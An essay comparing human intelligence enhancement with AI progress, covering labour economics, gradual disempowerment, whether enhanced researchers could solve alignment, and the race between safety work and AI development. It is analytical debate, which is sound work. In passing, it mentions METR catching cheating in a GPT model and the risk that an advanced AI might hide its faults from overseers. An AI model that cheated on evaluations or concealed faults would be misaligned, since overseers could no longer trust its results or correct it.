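The biggest difference between enhanced people and AI may be that AI can be copied. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that human expertise takes years to acquire and cannot be copied directly, whereas AI can work without fatigue and companies can quickly retrain it. If one enhanced person learns to find a particular kind of flaw, everyone else still has to learn it, but a company that trains one model to find it can use that model everywhere the next day.

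Signal speed alone does not determine speed of thought, because a brain does many things at once and a large AI model may perform billions of calculations to produce one word. AI still reads and writes text much faster than people do, and genetic enhancement would not change how fast a nerve can carry a signal.

AI's cost advantage is less clear on difficult work. In the GDPx test, the three leading models cost about $16 to $54 per attempted task. They failed most of the time, so by Tamindir's figures each success cost about $150 to $560. An employer would also have to pay someone to check which attempts had succeeded. An able person is still good value for work like this, but the person's advantage will shrink if AI becomes more reliable.

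The gap between AI and human enhancement is widest in how fast each can improve. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. With genetic enhancement, researchers would need two decades or more to learn from one generation before improving the next. Implants could improve faster, but replacing a brain implant takes another operation.

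Nobody knows how intelligent a human could become, but the limit may be well above anyone who has ever lived. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers would need to be only a step or two beyond Einstein to solve alignment. Keeping up with AI would be much harder, because a brain cannot grow to the size of a data centre.

### Hard ideas and ordinary jobs

A 30-point gain would matter most in work where one person's idea can benefit everyone. Once someone proves a theorem or finds a way to check an AI's goals, other people can use the result without being as clever. If a field needs such an idea, one person who can find it may contribute more than a thousand researchers without that ability.

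Most paid work is different because someone has to examine each patient or review each contract, so even a brilliant doctor can treat only so many people. Wages in these jobs also depend on the cheapest alternative. Suppose enhancement doubles a worker's output, but AI can do the job equally well at a tenth of the original cost. The enhanced worker would still cost five times as much as the AI for the same work. If the cost of AI halved every year, doubling a person's output would protect their job for about one extra year.

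People may not keep their advantage on hard intellectual problems either. *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude recently proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, concluded that AI no longer lacks raw intelligence and now mainly needs context and practical know-how. The article does not make clear how much the mathematician contributed to the proof.

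The AI Futures Project also cites preliminary results on research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. In these results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with answers that researchers could check.

If strongly enhanced people keep an advantage over AI anywhere, it will probably be in judgements that are hard to check. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, but it is much harder to check whether someone has understood what people would want from a superintelligence. METR's recent results suggest that AI is still weaker at judgements of this kind. An advantage there would make a small number of enhanced people valuable for alignment but do little to keep most people in work.

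### What happens when institutions no longer need workers?

If AI outcompetes people for jobs, they could lose influence over economies and governments as well as wages. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on people. US workers receive about 60% of national output, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security services.

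The authors describe how this dependence could disappear without any AI seizing power:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and competitors have to follow.
2. Income shifts from workers to the owners of AI, so ordinary consumers have less influence over what the economy produces.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens.
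4. Companies use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

People might remain comfortable while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that giving each AI system the right goals would not be enough to prevent this, because the pressure comes from competition between institutions.

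The argument is theoretical, and its weakest point is the link between work and influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and politicians court them. Citizens who owned shares in AI companies and kept their votes might be in a similar position. But retired people today live in countries that still depend on other people's work, so their example does not show that democracy would survive if almost nobody's work were needed.

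Enhancement could delay the process. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete. If enhanced people could do valuable tasks that AI could not, wages might rise for longer. But enhancement would have to benefit many workers to keep the state dependent on its citizens. A few thousand exceptional researchers might keep their own bargaining power, but they could not replace the taxes and labour of a whole population.

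Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to spend less on human skills that AI may soon replace. Parents considering genetic enhancement in 2032 would have to guess what work would be available in 2052. The economic case for enhancement would therefore be weak, though they might still want a healthy or intelligent child for other reasons.

Oversight jobs face the same pressure. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies with strict human oversight could lose to rivals that let AI make the decisions. An enhanced overseer who found faults faster would reduce that disadvantage, but every check would still take time and money. A law requiring all companies to have people approve certain decisions would remove most of the advantage of skipping the check where governments enforced it. It would protect the overseer's role with or without enhancement, though a more capable overseer might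 make the approval more meaningful.

Such laws, voting rights and shared ownership of AI offer people a way to keep influence without outperforming machines. Enhanced people might be better at designing these protections. But the protections will be easiest to win while governments and employers still need citizens, and on the fast forecasts that need could end before the first strongly enhanced child is born.

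## Would smarter people be better at aligning and overseeing AI?

Enhanced people would improve the control of AI only if greater intelligence helps with the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen think it would, at least for aligning a superintelligence. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Today's best researchers cannot reliably tell an alignment method that would work from one that only looks as if it would.
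2. People somewhat more intelligent than anyone alive today could tell the difference.
3. Such people would still have ordinary human motives.
4. A large group of them, given enough time, could therefore solve a problem that today's researchers cannot.

*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* quotes an earlier proposal to use cloning or embryo selection to produce many people as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, and to try to delay AI until they had grown up. The argument depends on having that time, and Benson-Tilsen accepts in an *FAQ* about timing that genetic methods would be almost useless if human-level AI arrived within 15 years.

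### Telling a real solution from a false one

In most fields, researchers can recover from their mistakes because experiments expose them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that scientists often keep believing a favourite theory until the evidence against it is overwhelming, and sometimes after that. They argue that one such mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. Their example of a better researcher is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it.

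Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that experiments on current systems reveal little, because the most important problems appear only in much more advanced AI. He also thinks that new ideas in alignment mostly rule approaches out, and that a researcher has to understand many of these dead ends before making progress. A large team of newcomers would therefore mostly repeat one another's work. If he is right, a few exceptional researchers would help more than many good ones.

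Other researchers treat alignment as an empirical problem that people can already work on. On this view, AI improves in steps, and many faults show up while a system is still weak enough to correct. Researchers can fix those faults and use the corrected system to help check the next one. The cheating that METR caught in GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat supports this view, because researchers can study it without waiting for a superintelligence.

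Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem too hard for the best human researchers would already be dangerous. They add that nobody has a reliable way to train an AI to produce good alignment ideas, or to check the ones it produces. This is a good objection to handing the whole problem to an AI, but it has less force against using AI to run experiments or look for errors in a proof, where people can check much of the work.

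The disagreement depends on whether the faults in today's systems resemble those a superintelligence would have, which no experiment can settle yet. If they do, ordinary researchers can learn from mistakes that do little harm, and it matters less that they are poor at recognising a solution in advance. But if a more capable system would hide its faults until nobody could stop it, success with weaker systems could make people overconfident.

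If ordinary researchers cannot recognise a working alignment method, as the first premise holds, they also could not confirm a solution that enhanced researchers announced. Governments would have to take the enhanced group's word for it. They could test the group's judgement on other questions. For example, if its members gave 200 predictions a 95% chance each, about 190 should come true. A good record would be reassuring, but it would cover only questions that someone could check, unlike the claim that the alignment method works.

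### Differences among the most able

The second premise assumes that extra ability remains useful even beyond the level of the best researchers alive. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the threshold hypothesis, according to which ability stops improving creativity above a certain level, or even reduces it.

The best evidence against a threshold comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY). It has followed American children who did exceptionally well before age 13 on the SAT, a university entrance exam. The exam is hard enough to distinguish between children who would all get top marks on a test for their own age.

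In one analysis reviewed in *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), researchers divided over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their SAT scores. More than 25 years later, the top quarter had achieved more than the bottom quarter. Their odds of having a doctorate were 3.56 times as high as the bottom quarter's, their odds of having a patent 3.01 times as high, and their odds of having an income in the national top 5% 2.31 times as high (RIOT IQ, *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence?*).

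About 13% of the study's top quarter by ability had a patent, compared with about 5% of the bottom quarter and 1% of the general population. Higher ability went with more invention, though most people in the top quarter had no patent.

Better education does not fully explain the difference. Park and colleagues (2008) studied 1,586 SMPY participants and found that, among people with the same level of degree, those with higher childhood maths scores had more patents and scientific publications.

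The pattern continues at higher scores. Lubinski and Benbow also describe two groups who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, nearly all with estimated IQs of 160 or more. Of the 320 people in the SMPY group, 44% earned a doctorate and 15% a patent. Of the 259 people from a similar programme at Duke University, 37% earned a doctorate and 9% a patent.

But interests and commitment also matter. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% as children with 586 graduate students from leading American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. The two groups were about equally successful by their mid-thirties. The graduate students were able, but they had also chosen science and stayed with it. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets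 and colleagues, 2010) likewise concludes that interests and lifestyle preferences, as well as ability, affect careers.

The kind of ability matters too. Of 563 SMPY participants who also took tests of spatial ability, 160 had published scholarly work or obtained a patent by age 48. Their childhood maths and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variance in which field they contributed to, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. Inventors tended to be stronger in spatial than verbal ability, while people who published in the humanities or social sciences tended to show the opposite pattern. If alignment needs both mathematics and philosophy, a method that raised IQ mainly through spatial ability might produce more inventors than alignment researchers.

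In another *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen makes the stronger claim that a person's likely benefit to the world grows much more between IQ 130 and 160 than between 100 and 130. He marks it "citation needed". SMPY shows that the benefits continue at high levels, but not that they grow faster there.

Rare discoveries offer some support for his claim. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* cites an estimate that about 100 scientists saved over 5.5 billion lives with discoveries such as penicillin and the measles vaccine. Others would probably have made many of these discoveries later, so the number of lives saved by these particular scientists is smaller, though still enormous.

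### Why the evidence does not reach +7 SD

Benson-Tilsen wants people 7 SDs above average, an IQ of 205. SMPY's most able participants were mostly around 4 SDs above average. Some got the maximum score on parts of the exam, so we can't tell from their scores how much higher their ability was. Nobody has observed people across most of the range from 4 to 7 SDs.

The SMPY results are also correlations. More able children may have had more encouragement or better schools, in which case raising ability alone would do less than the results suggest. Some of the rewards are competitive, since a university has a limited number of permanent posts. The most able candidates can win more of these posts without any increase in the total amount of good research.

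The bigger weakness is that thousands of people obtain patents and doctorates every year, whereas nobody can yet solve alignment. A higher patent rate does not show how much intelligence alignment requires. The necessary level could be just above that of today's best researchers, or beyond what any human brain can reach.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask for less than Benson-Tilsen. They want people only "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann, which requires a smaller extrapolation, but they do not say how large a step is. Cloning a great scientist would avoid the extrapolation, because the genome has already produced one exceptional person. But a clone would have a different upbringing and might only match the original, which would not meet Yudkowsky and Soares's standard.

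### Intelligence and judgement

To recognise a false solution, researchers have to notice when they are fooling themselves. The psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues have studied a closely related failing, myside bias, which is the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's own side. In one experiment, American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than an equally dangerous American car from German roads. Students with higher cognitive ability scores were about as biased as the rest. In a 2013 review, Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak concluded that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence.

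These findings are a serious problem for the second premise, because a smarter researcher who defends a favourite theory as stubbornly as everyone else could make more sophisticated mistakes. But the findings come mostly from university students, so they do not rule out a different pattern at much higher levels of ability.

Forecasting tournaments, in which people estimate the chances of future events, are more encouraging. In the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers started in 2011, more intelligent volunteers made more accurate forecasts. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that ordinary volunteers scored higher on intelligence tests than about 70% of the public, and the best forecasters higher than about 80%. The best forecasters were therefore only about 5 IQ points ahead of the ordinary volunteers.

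Tetlock and Gardner found that a commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving oneself predicted forecasting success about three times as strongly as intelligence did. Most of the volunteer forecasters were already fairly intelligent, which may have made intelligence look less important than it is. They also learned how their forecasts had turned out, often within months, whereas alignment researchers might not get that feedback until it was too late.

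In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen answers that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, so better thinking should improve them. He accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but argues that this is harder when a danger feels concrete. For example, people who understand how viruses spread recoil from a used needle, even though they cannot see the virus. But most people recoil because someone taught them about infection, so the example is better evidence for the value of knowledge than for the value of exceptional intelligence.

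One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* calculated that about 11 million people should have an IQ above 145, but said almost none of them work on the risks of AI. The reader concluded that strategic competence, which includes knowing what to work on, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, more intelligent people might not fix the world's poor strategy, and might create harder strategic problems.

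Benson-Tilsen thinks 11 million is a large overestimate, because it comes from applying an average from rich, healthy countries to the whole world. The reader's later estimates ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million. Even 1 million would be far more than the number of people who work on AI risk, so the objection still holds.

Intelligence could still affect whether people work on AI risk, even if few highly intelligent people do. For example, if 1,000 people worked on AI risk and 100 of them had an IQ above 145, then, using the original 11 million, about 1 in 110,000 people above 145 would do this work, compared with about 1 in 9 million of everyone else. The more intelligent group would be about 80 times as likely to do it, but at that rate, another million people with IQs above 145 would add only nine researchers. Many people above 145 who don't work on AI risk may also have considered the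 risk and disagreed about it, or preferred their existing work, which is not necessarily poor judgement.

Benson-Tilsen replied to the reader that strategic competence, like philosophical ability or skill at organising a large group, takes high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has yet identified. A higher IQ would help people with those traits achieve much more, while others could use intelligence to make up for lacking them, but only with great effort and the right ideas to draw on.

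If this is right, the number of enhanced people matters a lot. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has all the other traits, regardless of IQ. If everyone gained 30 IQ points, the number of people with those traits and an IQ above 145 would rise more than a hundredfold, even though nobody had become wiser. But a programme that produced 1,000 children a year with an average IQ of 150 would add only about six such people in ten years.

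Benson-Tilsen also says that alignment requires traits that have less to do with IQ, including patience, humility and a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail. The need for these traits could limit the benefit of greater intelligence. If half the time on a project goes on work that a higher IQ does not speed up, doing the rest twice as fast cuts the total time by a quarter, and even doing it instantly would only cut the total in half. He therefore wants research into how to encourage these traits, for example through better parenting.

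### Would enhanced people keep human values?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned" because people share basic motives and emotions and can usually follow one another's reasoning. On the book's website, they add that people have some chance of telling who is truly kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. They argue that people can't judge an AI trained to sound friendly in the same way, because its inner workings may be nothing like a person's.

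Critics object that nobody can fully explain how a human brain reaches its decisions either. Someone who distrusts an AI because its mind is opaque should also distrust a person with an IQ of 300, who would be just as hard to understand and might want status as much as anyone else.

Defenders reply that good behaviour has different sources in humans and AI. A language model may give kind answers because training rewarded them, without having anything like concern for people. In that case, nobody can predict how a much more capable version would behave. Most people care about others at least to some extent, and a modest, gradual increase in intelligence would leave their basic brain architecture unchanged.

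The careers of people in the top 1 in 10,000 give this reply some support, because they reflect recognisable human ambitions. Lubinski and Benbow's examples include a co-director of an organ-transplant centre, a lawyer who argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court, and a professional poker player. But the researchers did not record how kind these people were, and people with ordinary motives can still be cruel or greedy for power. Someone could therefore keep human values and still be unsafe to trust with a superintelligence.

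Genetic changes might also shift personality. By the same rough calculation that gave a 0.8 SD fall in conscientiousness, a 50-point gain would lower agreeableness by about a third of an SD, moving an average person to roughly the 37th percentile. This change would be undesirable, though small enough to leave a recognisably human personality.

Upbringing could matter more than genes. Benson-Tilsen worries that society would be worse at teaching values to unusually intelligent children, and worse at noticing when they were lying, mistaken or overconfident. They might become selfish or reckless if other people persecuted them, or stop listening to advice if they were always cleverer than everyone around them.

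To avoid such problems, Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to start out visibly altruistic, become more intelligent slowly, and work in a well-designed institution, though they accept that fears of a power grab are reasonable. The first two conditions suit adults, whose characters other people already know, but not embryo selection or germline editing, because nobody can assess an embryo's character and the child has the full genetic change from the start.

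Benson-Tilsen, who favours genetic methods, assumes they would be available to everyone. He considers it impractical and ethically fraught to offer them only to morally good people. An institution could still choose among the enhanced people once they had grown up, judging them by about 20 years of behaviour. But an applicant much more intelligent than the interviewers might be able to fool them.

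Adult methods have the opposite weakness. Artificial links or grafted nerve cells would rewire the brain, so it would be less safe to assume that a person's motives stayed the same. Doctors could at least add the links gradually and switch them off if the person's behaviour changed.

The second and third premises are also in tension. The further people are beyond today's best researchers, the more likely they are to solve alignment, but the harder it is to predict their behavior from experience with ordinary humans. The plan needs people who are smart enough to solve the problem but similar enough to ordinary humans for others to trust them. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that intelligence one or two steps beyond Einstein's would meet both requirements, but there is no evidence yet that any level of intelligence does.

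### Inventing a method and supervising systems

The argument is about inventing an alignment method, which is different from supervising AI systems every day. A few people can spend years finding a method that everyone else can then use, but a supervisor has to make one decision after another, often quickly and on subjects that change from hour to hour.

Exceptional intelligence would help less with overseeing AI than with aligning it, because oversight also depends on attention, knowledge of the subject and authority. More intelligent reviewers might understand difficult code better, but that helps little if they approve it after a quick glance.

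Supervision also takes far more people. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A year's cohort of 1,000 enhanced people could fill only about 240 such posts, even if none of them chose another career. Supervision would also be a poor use of people whom the plan had created to solve problems that nobody else could.

Smarter people could do more for supervision by improving the methods that other overseers use. For example, an enhanced researcher might find a better test for deception, or a way to divide a hard judgement into steps that an ordinary reviewer can check. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that smarter people would also design better treaties and government policies, which could help even if alignment proved too hard for them.

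## Would enhancement speed up AI safety more than AI development?

Enhanced people could choose their own careers, and some would build AI. Enhancements that made safety researchers more capable would probably do the same for AI developers. Enhancement could therefore speed up the development of both dangerous AI and the means of controlling it, and its effect on safety depends on which it speeds up more.

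### A simple race

Suppose that at today's pace, researchers need 30 years to learn how to make very advanced AI safe, and developers need 20 years to build it. Dangerous AI then arrives 10 years before researchers know how to make it safe. If enhancement doubles both groups' speed, safety research takes 15 years and development takes 10. The gap shrinks to five years, but dangerous AI still comes first, and it comes a decade sooner than it would have without enhancement.

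Safety finishes first only if:

safety speed-up ÷ AI speed-up > 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5

So if AI development becomes twice as fast, safety research has to become more than three times as fast.

The threshold of 1.5 assumes that enhancement starts today. If it starts in 10 years, safety work has 20 years left and AI development has 10, so the threshold rises to 2. If it starts in 15 years, the threshold is 3, and if it starts after 20 years, no speed-up is enough. Slowing AI development by more than a third from the start would let safety work finish first without any enhancement.

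### Differential technological development

The principle of differential technological development, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, applies here. He argued that people should try to slow technologies that raise the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, and speed up those that lower it. The order in which technologies arrive matters even if nobody can prevent a dangerous one forever. A vaccine that is ready before an epidemic saves more people than one developed while the disease spreads.

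This principle is hard to apply to enhancement, which makes people better at both safe and dangerous work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen lists activities that affect the risk from AI, such as alignment research, lawmaking and AI development, and asks how much enhancement would speed up each. He gives the case for enhancement in *HIA and X-risk part 1* and the case against it in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He wrote part 2 to test his own view and doesn't believe every argument in it. In *New cause area* (2026), he says that enhancement is probably quite helpful but that he is not sure.

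He assumes that any advance in AI capabilities brings the danger closer, but some work is both safety and capabilities research. For example, training language models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots much more useful.

### Why safety might gain more

Benson-Tilsen argues that achieving good outcomes takes more ideas than causing bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Making a pile of nuclear fuel melt down is also easier than getting usable energy from it. He thinks building an AI that causes havoc likewise takes less understanding than building one that benefits people.

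Developers can also learn by trial and error, because a failed attempt to build a powerful AI usually does little harm and they can try again. Safety researchers may get only one chance with a superintelligence, so they have to work out more of the answer in advance. Benson-Tilsen concludes that extra brainpower should help safety more than AI development.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because needing more ideas is also a reason to expect safety to take longer. The outcome of the race depends on how much of each side's time goes on hard thinking rather than on building data centres, running experiments or waiting for permission. The table uses the 30 and 20 years from the earlier example, on the assumption that enhancement makes hard thinking four times as fast and speeds up nothing else.

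| Share of safety time spent on hard thinking | Share of AI development time | Safety takes | Dangerous AI takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 9.8 years | 12.5 years |
| 90% | 90% | 9.8 years | 6.5 years |
| 50% | 90% | 18.8 years | 6.5 years |

Enhancement speeds up AI safety more than AI development only in the top row. Nobody has measured these shares, and they could change. For example, AI development might depend mainly on chips and electricity for some years, and then on a new idea once adding chips stops helping.

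Benson-Tilsen also argues that enhancement could weaken the motives for building advanced AI. People want advanced AI partly because it might cure diseases, extend life and make goods cheaper. If millions of enhanced people were already doing these things, there would be less reason to risk building it, and companies would find the risk harder to justify in public. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research. He cites the long historical trend towards better health, more leisure and less war as evidence that prosperity makes societies behave better.

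But the leading AI developers work in some of the richest countries, so prosperity has not removed the motive to build AI so far. Companies also build AI for profit and to keep up with competitors. An enhanced scientist would still need a salary, so a company that expected AI to do the same work more cheaply would want the AI.

Smarter developers might also see the danger and stop. Benson-Tilsen compares them to someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood and is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. He adds that AI developers can dismiss today's critics as not understanding the technology. They would find that harder if many people who were plainly more intelligent, and knew more about AI, told them to stop.

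But a high salary gives even very intelligent people a reason to deceive themselves. The argument also assumes that developers continue because they have misjudged the danger. A developer who thinks that a rival will build the same system anyway could fully understand the danger and still continue.

Benson-Tilsen answers many objections by arguing that the problems they describe themselves need more brainpower to solve. For example, if society steers too many clever people into building AI, enhanced people could help work out how to steer them elsewhere. That could be true in the long run, but the first enhanced adults would choose their careers before anyone had solved the problem.

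### Why AI development might gain more

AI developers can run an experiment, quickly see whether the model improves and adjust it. On Benson-Tilsen's view of alignment, safety researchers can test much less.

Ideas in AI development also combine easily. A new training method may work with many existing model designs and datasets, so other researchers can try new combinations. This lets many teams work in parallel, which is harder in alignment if each newcomer first has to learn about past dead ends. Advances in neighbouring fields, such as faster chips and better algorithms, also help people build almost any kind of AI more than they help people make it safe.

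Benson-Tilsen thinks moderately able people can contribute more to AI development than to alignment, which would be a reason not to give everyone a small boost. But a small boost has the largest proportional effect on the number of exceptionally able people. A 5-point IQ gain for everyone would roughly quadruple the number of people above 160 and only about double the number above 130. On his view, a method that helped only people of average ability would be worse for safety, because it would add developers without adding exceptional researchers.

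Money and recruitment could also draw enhanced children into AI development when they grow up. AI companies offer high pay and status, and Benson-Tilsen notes that people have kept joining them despite years of warnings. Enhanced children would face the same incentives and hear the same warnings, and companies with large budgets could seek them out. Society rewards safety research less because its benefits are mainly long-term and go to other people. Benson-Tilsen gives no figures for these claims.

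Being the smaller field does give safety one advantage in recruitment. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 AI developers, and 2,100 enhanced people join them. If the newcomers divide in proportion to the fields' current sizes, 100 go into safety and 2,000 into AI development, and each field grows by 10%. If 700 go into safety instead, that field grows by 70% and AI development by only 7%. The ratio of the speed-ups is then about 1.6, just enough for safety to finish first if it would otherwise take 30 years and AI development 20.

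This example assumes that each newcomer contributes as much as an existing worker and that doubling the number of workers doubles the speed of progress. Benson-Tilsen doubts the second assumption for alignment. The example still suggests that what enhanced people choose to work on could matter as much as how intelligent they are. Someone who funds enhancement to make AI safer would also have to fund attractive jobs in safety.

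Even equal progress may not be enough, because people who want to build a safe superintelligence must first solve most of the problems involved in building a dangerous one. Benson-Tilsen argues that someone would therefore probably build a dangerous one first, with or without enhancement, and that enhancement would only make this happen sooner. His argument applies to plans that rely on building a safe AI before anyone builds a dangerous one. It is weaker if researchers use their results to persuade governments to stop AI development, or if every developer adopts the safe method.

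### Large-scale engineering and exploratory research

Benson-Tilsen divides AI development roughly into "Red" and "Blue" research. Red research is large-scale engineering, in which companies apply far more computing power to ideas that already work fairly well. Blue research looks for new ideas about how intelligence works. He describes these as two ends of a range, and many projects fall between them.

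| | Large-scale engineering (Red) | Exploratory research (Blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Main needs | Money, chips, energy and large teams | Difficult new ideas |
| Main danger | Most likely to set off a sudden leap in AI at any given time | Brings advanced AI closer in the long run |
| Visibility | Data centres, products and big salaries are easy to spot | Someone with an ordinary computer can do it |
| Likely effect of enhancement | Small direct gain, but more investment and recruits | Large direct gain |

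Enhancement would help exploratory research most directly, because the difficulty of the ideas limits its progress. Benson-Tilsen thinks this research would also attract many enhanced people, who may like ambitious technical puzzles they can work on alone. Small groups that now work separately could start to build on one another's ideas.

Enhanced researchers could undermine the plan to halt AI development while they work on alignment. Governments can enforce a halt by monitoring chips and data centres, but they cannot easily monitor people's thinking. Enhanced researchers might discover how to build a dangerous AI with far less computing power, and the halt would then fail even though nobody had built a forbidden data centre. A longer halt would give them more time to make such a discovery.

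Large-scale engineering is easier to regulate, but the companies doing it are rich and concentrated, so they can lobby hard against regulation. Benson-Tilsen also worries that these companies would speed up if they expected enhanced people to overtake them or shut them down. A government that saw a rival country enhancing its citizens might rush to build AI for the same reason.

### Laws depend on slow persuasion

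Enhancement may do little to speed up laws against dangerous AI research. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, but they have to reach many people, and those people need time to think and decide what they want. Politicians are busy with other matters and have to negotiate with one another. Most of the voters and politicians involved would not be enhanced, so they would not do any of this faster.

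Even if enhancement speeds up safety research and AI development equally, it can make safety measures arrive too late when they would otherwise have been ready in time. Suppose that safety research needs 15 years, governments need another 4 to put its results into law, and dangerous AI is 20 years away. The laws would be in place a year before dangerous AI arrives. If enhancement doubles the speed of both kinds of research but not of lawmaking, the laws would be in place in 11.5 years, but dangerous AI would arrive in 10.

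Benson-Tilsen adds that control could fail suddenly. Tax authorities and copyright holders can cope with some evasion, but past a certain point they lose control. AI regulators might similarly cope until developers became slightly too quick or too clever for them. Arguments over enhancement could make this worse by taking up politicians' attention or setting countries against one another.

The people who adopted enhancement first might also be unusually willing to break rules. A government that ignored international pressure not to enhance its citizens might ignore a treaty on AI too. Parents who chose a controversial treatment might be more optimistic about technology than average, and pass that on to their children. If enhancement became safe, legal and common, the people who adopted it should differ less from everyone else in these ways.

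The case for net harm relies mostly on conditions that already exist, such as the money in AI and the slowness of lawmaking, while much of the case for net benefit relies on predictions about how enhanced people and a richer society would behave. That makes enhancement hard to defend as a safety measure on its own. It is easier to defend alongside a law that slows AI development, if the law also covers exploratory research.

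### The Reversal Test

Some opposition to enhancement may come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a study of Californian electricity customers. Of those with a reliable supply, about 60% wanted to keep it, and only 6% preferred a cheaper, less reliable one. Of those who already had the less reliable supply, 58% wanted to keep it, and only 6% preferred to pay more for the reliable one.

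To check for this bias, Bostrom and Ord suggest asking people who think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences whether lowering it would have good ones. Most would say no. They then have to explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it, which would be a surprising coincidence. If they cannot, they may be favouring what they are used to.

Benson-Tilsen applies the test to AI. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest one, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce the danger. He calls this a three-line proof but says it is not really a proof.

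The reversal test could fail when safety work is racing AI development. Suppose safety needs 30 more years of work and AI development needs 20. Halving everyone's speed makes these 60 and 40 years, and doubling it makes them 15 and 10. Safety work finishes after AI development in every case, so a person can consistently believe that neither change would help. Someone could also accept the reversal and say that less intelligent people would be safer because they would take longer to build dangerous AI.

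A better answer to the test is that society has adapted to present levels of ability, which Benson-Tilsen includes among his arguments against enhancement. Laws, schools and police forces developed among people of roughly today's intelligence, and so did whatever capacity society has to control dangerous technology. A rapid rise or fall in intelligence could disrupt them. The present level would then be safer than nearby levels because society has adapted to it.

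The test allows for answers like this. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might do no good, because clothes, buildings and vehicles are designed for people of today's height. They argue that intelligence is different, since adapting to it would be a one-time burden and the benefits would be permanent. That argument works when adapting means redesigning school courses or tax rules, but it is much weaker if the harms of adapting could include human extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits.

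Bostrom and Ord also offer a Double Reversal Test. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly make up for the damage. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will gradually become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had enhanced themselves in the first place, so they conclude that enhancement would be good, even after allowing for the difficulties of adapting.

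The example is persuasive partly because the poison wears off gradually, which gives institutions time to adjust. It therefore supports slow enhancement better than it supports a treatment that made thousands of adults far more intelligent within a year. It also leaves out any race with a dangerous technology. People might well want to delay the recovery if they thought it would bring a catastrophe sooner.

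Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie somewhere within a wide range than a narrow one. Strong enhancement is a large change. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to meet its challenge.

### Greater power without better morals

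Benson-Tilsen compares some kinds of enhancement to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu similarly argued in 2008 that science keeps increasing the harm a small group can do, and that cognitive enhancement would speed science up. Even if very few people wanted to cause a catastrophe, a large population would contain some who did.

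The risk that someone deliberately causes a global catastrophe depends partly on how many people have the means to do it. Suppose that one in a million people with the means would choose to use them. If 1,000 people have the means, the chance that at least one of them would use them is about 0.1%. If a million people do, the chance is about 63%. Cognitive enhancement could increase the number of people with the means without making anyone more willing to use them.

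Persson and Savulescu's argument also depends on it being easier to harm people than to benefit them. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but rarely have the chance to save as many. A life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them can end it. Persson and Savulescu include AI among the technologies that could give many more people the power to destroy life on Earth.

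They propose moral enhancement, which means improving people's motives, particularly their altruism and sense of justice, through education as well as drugs, genetic methods or other biological means. In 2008 they wrote that if safe and effective methods ever existed, there would be strong reasons to make them compulsory. They accepted that very little was possible at the time.

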